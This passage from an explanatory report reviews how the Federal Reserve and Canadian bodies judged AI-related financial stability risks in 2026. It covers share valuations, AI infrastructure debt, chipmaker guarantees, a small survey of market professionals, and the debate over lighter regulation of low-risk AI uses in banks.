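As of early December, the Council does not appear to have published its own assessment of AI share prices or AI-related borrowing in 2026, though its annual report, usually released in December, may still be coming. Its chair, Scott Bessent, was involved in April's meeting with bank chiefs about Mythos, but that meeting concerned cyber risk and did not amount to a formal finding by the Council. According to Taft, a partnership between the Treasury and industry also produced a glossary of AI terms and a framework for managing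 AI risks at financial firms. Both are meant to help firms use AI, so they are closer to FINRA's advice than to Bailey's warning about markets.

The Bank of Canada does the comparable work in Canada. It co-hosted the October 2025 workshop on AI and financial stability in FIFAI II, the workshop series OSFI helped to run, and OSFI's page for the series' March 2026 final report lists it among the sponsors. According to that report, AI risks had outgrown the principles from FIFAI's first round because firms were adopting AI quickly, the technology had advanced and AI was increasingly changing the external risks firms face.

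This is not a Bank of Canada finding on share prices, and the Bank does not necessarily agree with everything in a report it sponsors. Its own view of AI valuations in 2026 is therefore much less clear than the Federal Reserve's.

### What the Federal Reserve found in 2026

The Federal Reserve distinguishes shocks, which are hard to predict, from vulnerabilities, which would worsen the damage from a shock. For example, a cyber attack is a shock, and a hedge fund's large debt is a vulnerability. The Fed monitors four kinds of vulnerability: high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and the risk that investors suddenly withdraw their money.

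In its May report, the Federal Reserve judged that asset prices were high. One of its measures was the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with the profits that analysts expect over the next 12 months. A $100 share has a ratio of 20 if analysts expect the company to earn $5 per share. If the company earns only $2.50, investors who bought at $100 will have paid 40 times its earnings.

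The forward ratio can make shares look reasonably priced when profit forecasts are too optimistic, which is a serious drawback if the worry is that investors expect too much from AI. The Bank of England's measure, which uses the past ten years of profits, has the opposite weakness.

The Federal Reserve also reported in May that hedge funds' leverage was near a record high and that a few large funds accounted for much of it. Other parts of the system looked safer. Banks had plenty of capital, brokers' leverage was low, and business and household debt had fallen to its lowest level relative to the economy since the early 2000s. These findings support Bailey's concern about leverage among professional investors. They give less reason to worry about household debt in general, although a minority who own AI shares could still have borrowed heavily.

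In the next report, published on 13 November, the Federal Reserve attributed high share prices partly to enthusiasm for AI, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). The forward price-to-earnings ratio had fallen over the past year because analysts expected higher profits, but it was still above its historical median. Hedge funds' leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013.

### The growing concern about AI debt

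Concern about AI companies' debts grew over the year. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* that the Federal Reserve's economists were not yet very concerned about technology companies' borrowing. By November, this borrowing had become a major subject of the stability report.

By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt linked to advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. According to Yicai, this borrowing had grown from less than 6% of investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. The Bank of England's figure for AI debt issued by the start of October is much lower, at about $450 billion, probably because the two central banks defined AI-related debt differently.

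The Federal Reserve also described how chipmakers support their customers' borrowing. Suppose a small cloud company borrows $80 million to buy chips, and the chipmaker guarantees the lender that the chips will still be worth $50 million in three years. If they are worth only $30 million by then, the chipmaker has to cover the $20 million difference. This is most likely to happen when demand for AI computing is weak, so the chipmaker would have to pay just as its own sales were falling.

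Debt for AI infrastructure, together with guarantees and leases that have not yet begun, may exceed $3 trillion, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. The Federal Reserve said that under these arrangements, large companies might absorb the losses of smaller ones, which would protect the rest of the financial system. It also said the large companies could have much more to lose in a downturn than their balance sheets show.

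The first effect depends on the large companies staying financially strong. A company that earns $100 billion a year can easily pay $5 billion on a guarantee. It would have much more trouble paying if dozens of guarantees came due in the same year, its own investments in AI developers lost value and lenders wanted higher interest.

The Federal Reserve's November findings are the best US support for Bailey's market warning because they draw on detailed data about debt and leverage. Their timing also matters, since Bailey wrote in August and the report appeared a week before the heavy falls of 20 November. But the Federal Reserve also thought the banking system was sound, which makes losses on AI shares less likely to spread as widely as mortgage losses did in 2008.

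### What the 87% figure means

The Federal Reserve's survey of market professionals received more attention than its data. The New York branch asks people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms which risks worry them. In September and October, 87% named AI, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). The share was 9% in spring 2025 and 30% that autumn, according to Federal Reserve figures, and 50% in spring 2026.

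The survey is small. The spring 2026 round had 20 respondents, so the 50% who named AI were ten people. The published autumn percentages would fit a group of 23, in which 20 people named AI, 12 named a fall in risky assets, 11 named higher long-term interest rates, ten named cyber attacks and ten named government debt. The rise since 2025 is too large to dismiss, but a change of a few points between two surveys would mean very little.

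The survey counted how often people mentioned each risk, though the headline in International Business Times calls AI the "biggest threat". Yicai reported that respondents expected cyber attacks and unsustainable government debt to have the most severe consequences. The AI category also combines several worries, including share prices, complex financing and AI-enabled attacks, so two people who named AI may have been worried about quite different events.

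The survey reports its respondents' opinions, and in May the Federal Reserve warned readers not to treat them as its own view. Its officials have nevertheless given the subject a lot of attention. On 16 November, Governor Michael Barr gave a speech on AI and financial stability, his fourth in a year devoted entirely to AI (Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*).

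### The case for lighter rules

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter regulation of some uses of AI. In a speech on 7 July 2026, she described working with regulators in other countries to emphasise innovation in banking, including the use of AI. Campbell (2026), in the headline of *Bowman*, summed up her position as a "lighter regulatory touch" for low-risk uses.

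A bank might use one AI model to summarise the minutes of internal meetings and another to decide who gets a mortgage. A mistake in a summary may mean an employee has to correct a paragraph, but mistakes in the mortgage model may lead the bank to turn away thousands of good borrowers or lend to people who cannot repay. Putting both models through the same six-month review would waste time that the bank's experts could spend on the mortgage model.

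Heavy rules can also make a bank less safe. If, for example, a bank has to wait nine months for approval to use an AI tool that sorts security alerts, attackers can use new models in the meantime. Bailey and OSFI both saw benefits in using AI for defence, so they have reason to want quick approval for such tools, as long as the bank tests them properly.

Bowman's position and Bailey's warnings are therefore mostly compatible. Bailey worried about expensive shares, borrowed money and attackers with powerful models. Simpler rules for a tool that summarises minutes would have little effect on any of these. Bailey did not ask for stricter regulation of every AI tool in a bank, and the FSB's practices for firms are voluntary. OSFI similarly advised institutions to match their controls on software changes to the risks of the AI they adopt.

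A conflict could arise over what counts as low risk. If 500 banks use the same AI model to summarise documents, each may reasonably treat it as a minor tool. But if the supplier's software can read files on the banks' internal networks, an attacker who breaks into the supplier may reach all 500 banks. A supervisor who assesses each bank separately would miss this danger.

Supervisors could still find such a problem under lighter rules. A bank could skip a long review of its summarising tool but still report who supplies it and which systems it can access. That would take the bank very little work, and the supervisor could use the reports from all 500 banks to see how many depend on the same company.

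The minimum standards that OSFI is considering are harder to reconcile with Bowman's approach. Routledge wants a basic level of safety at every institution so that a weak one does not endanger the others. If the standards cover essentials such as patching, backups and agents' access rights, they would leave plenty of room to treat simple tools more lightly. Requiring the same tests for every use of AI would conflict directly with Bowman's approach.
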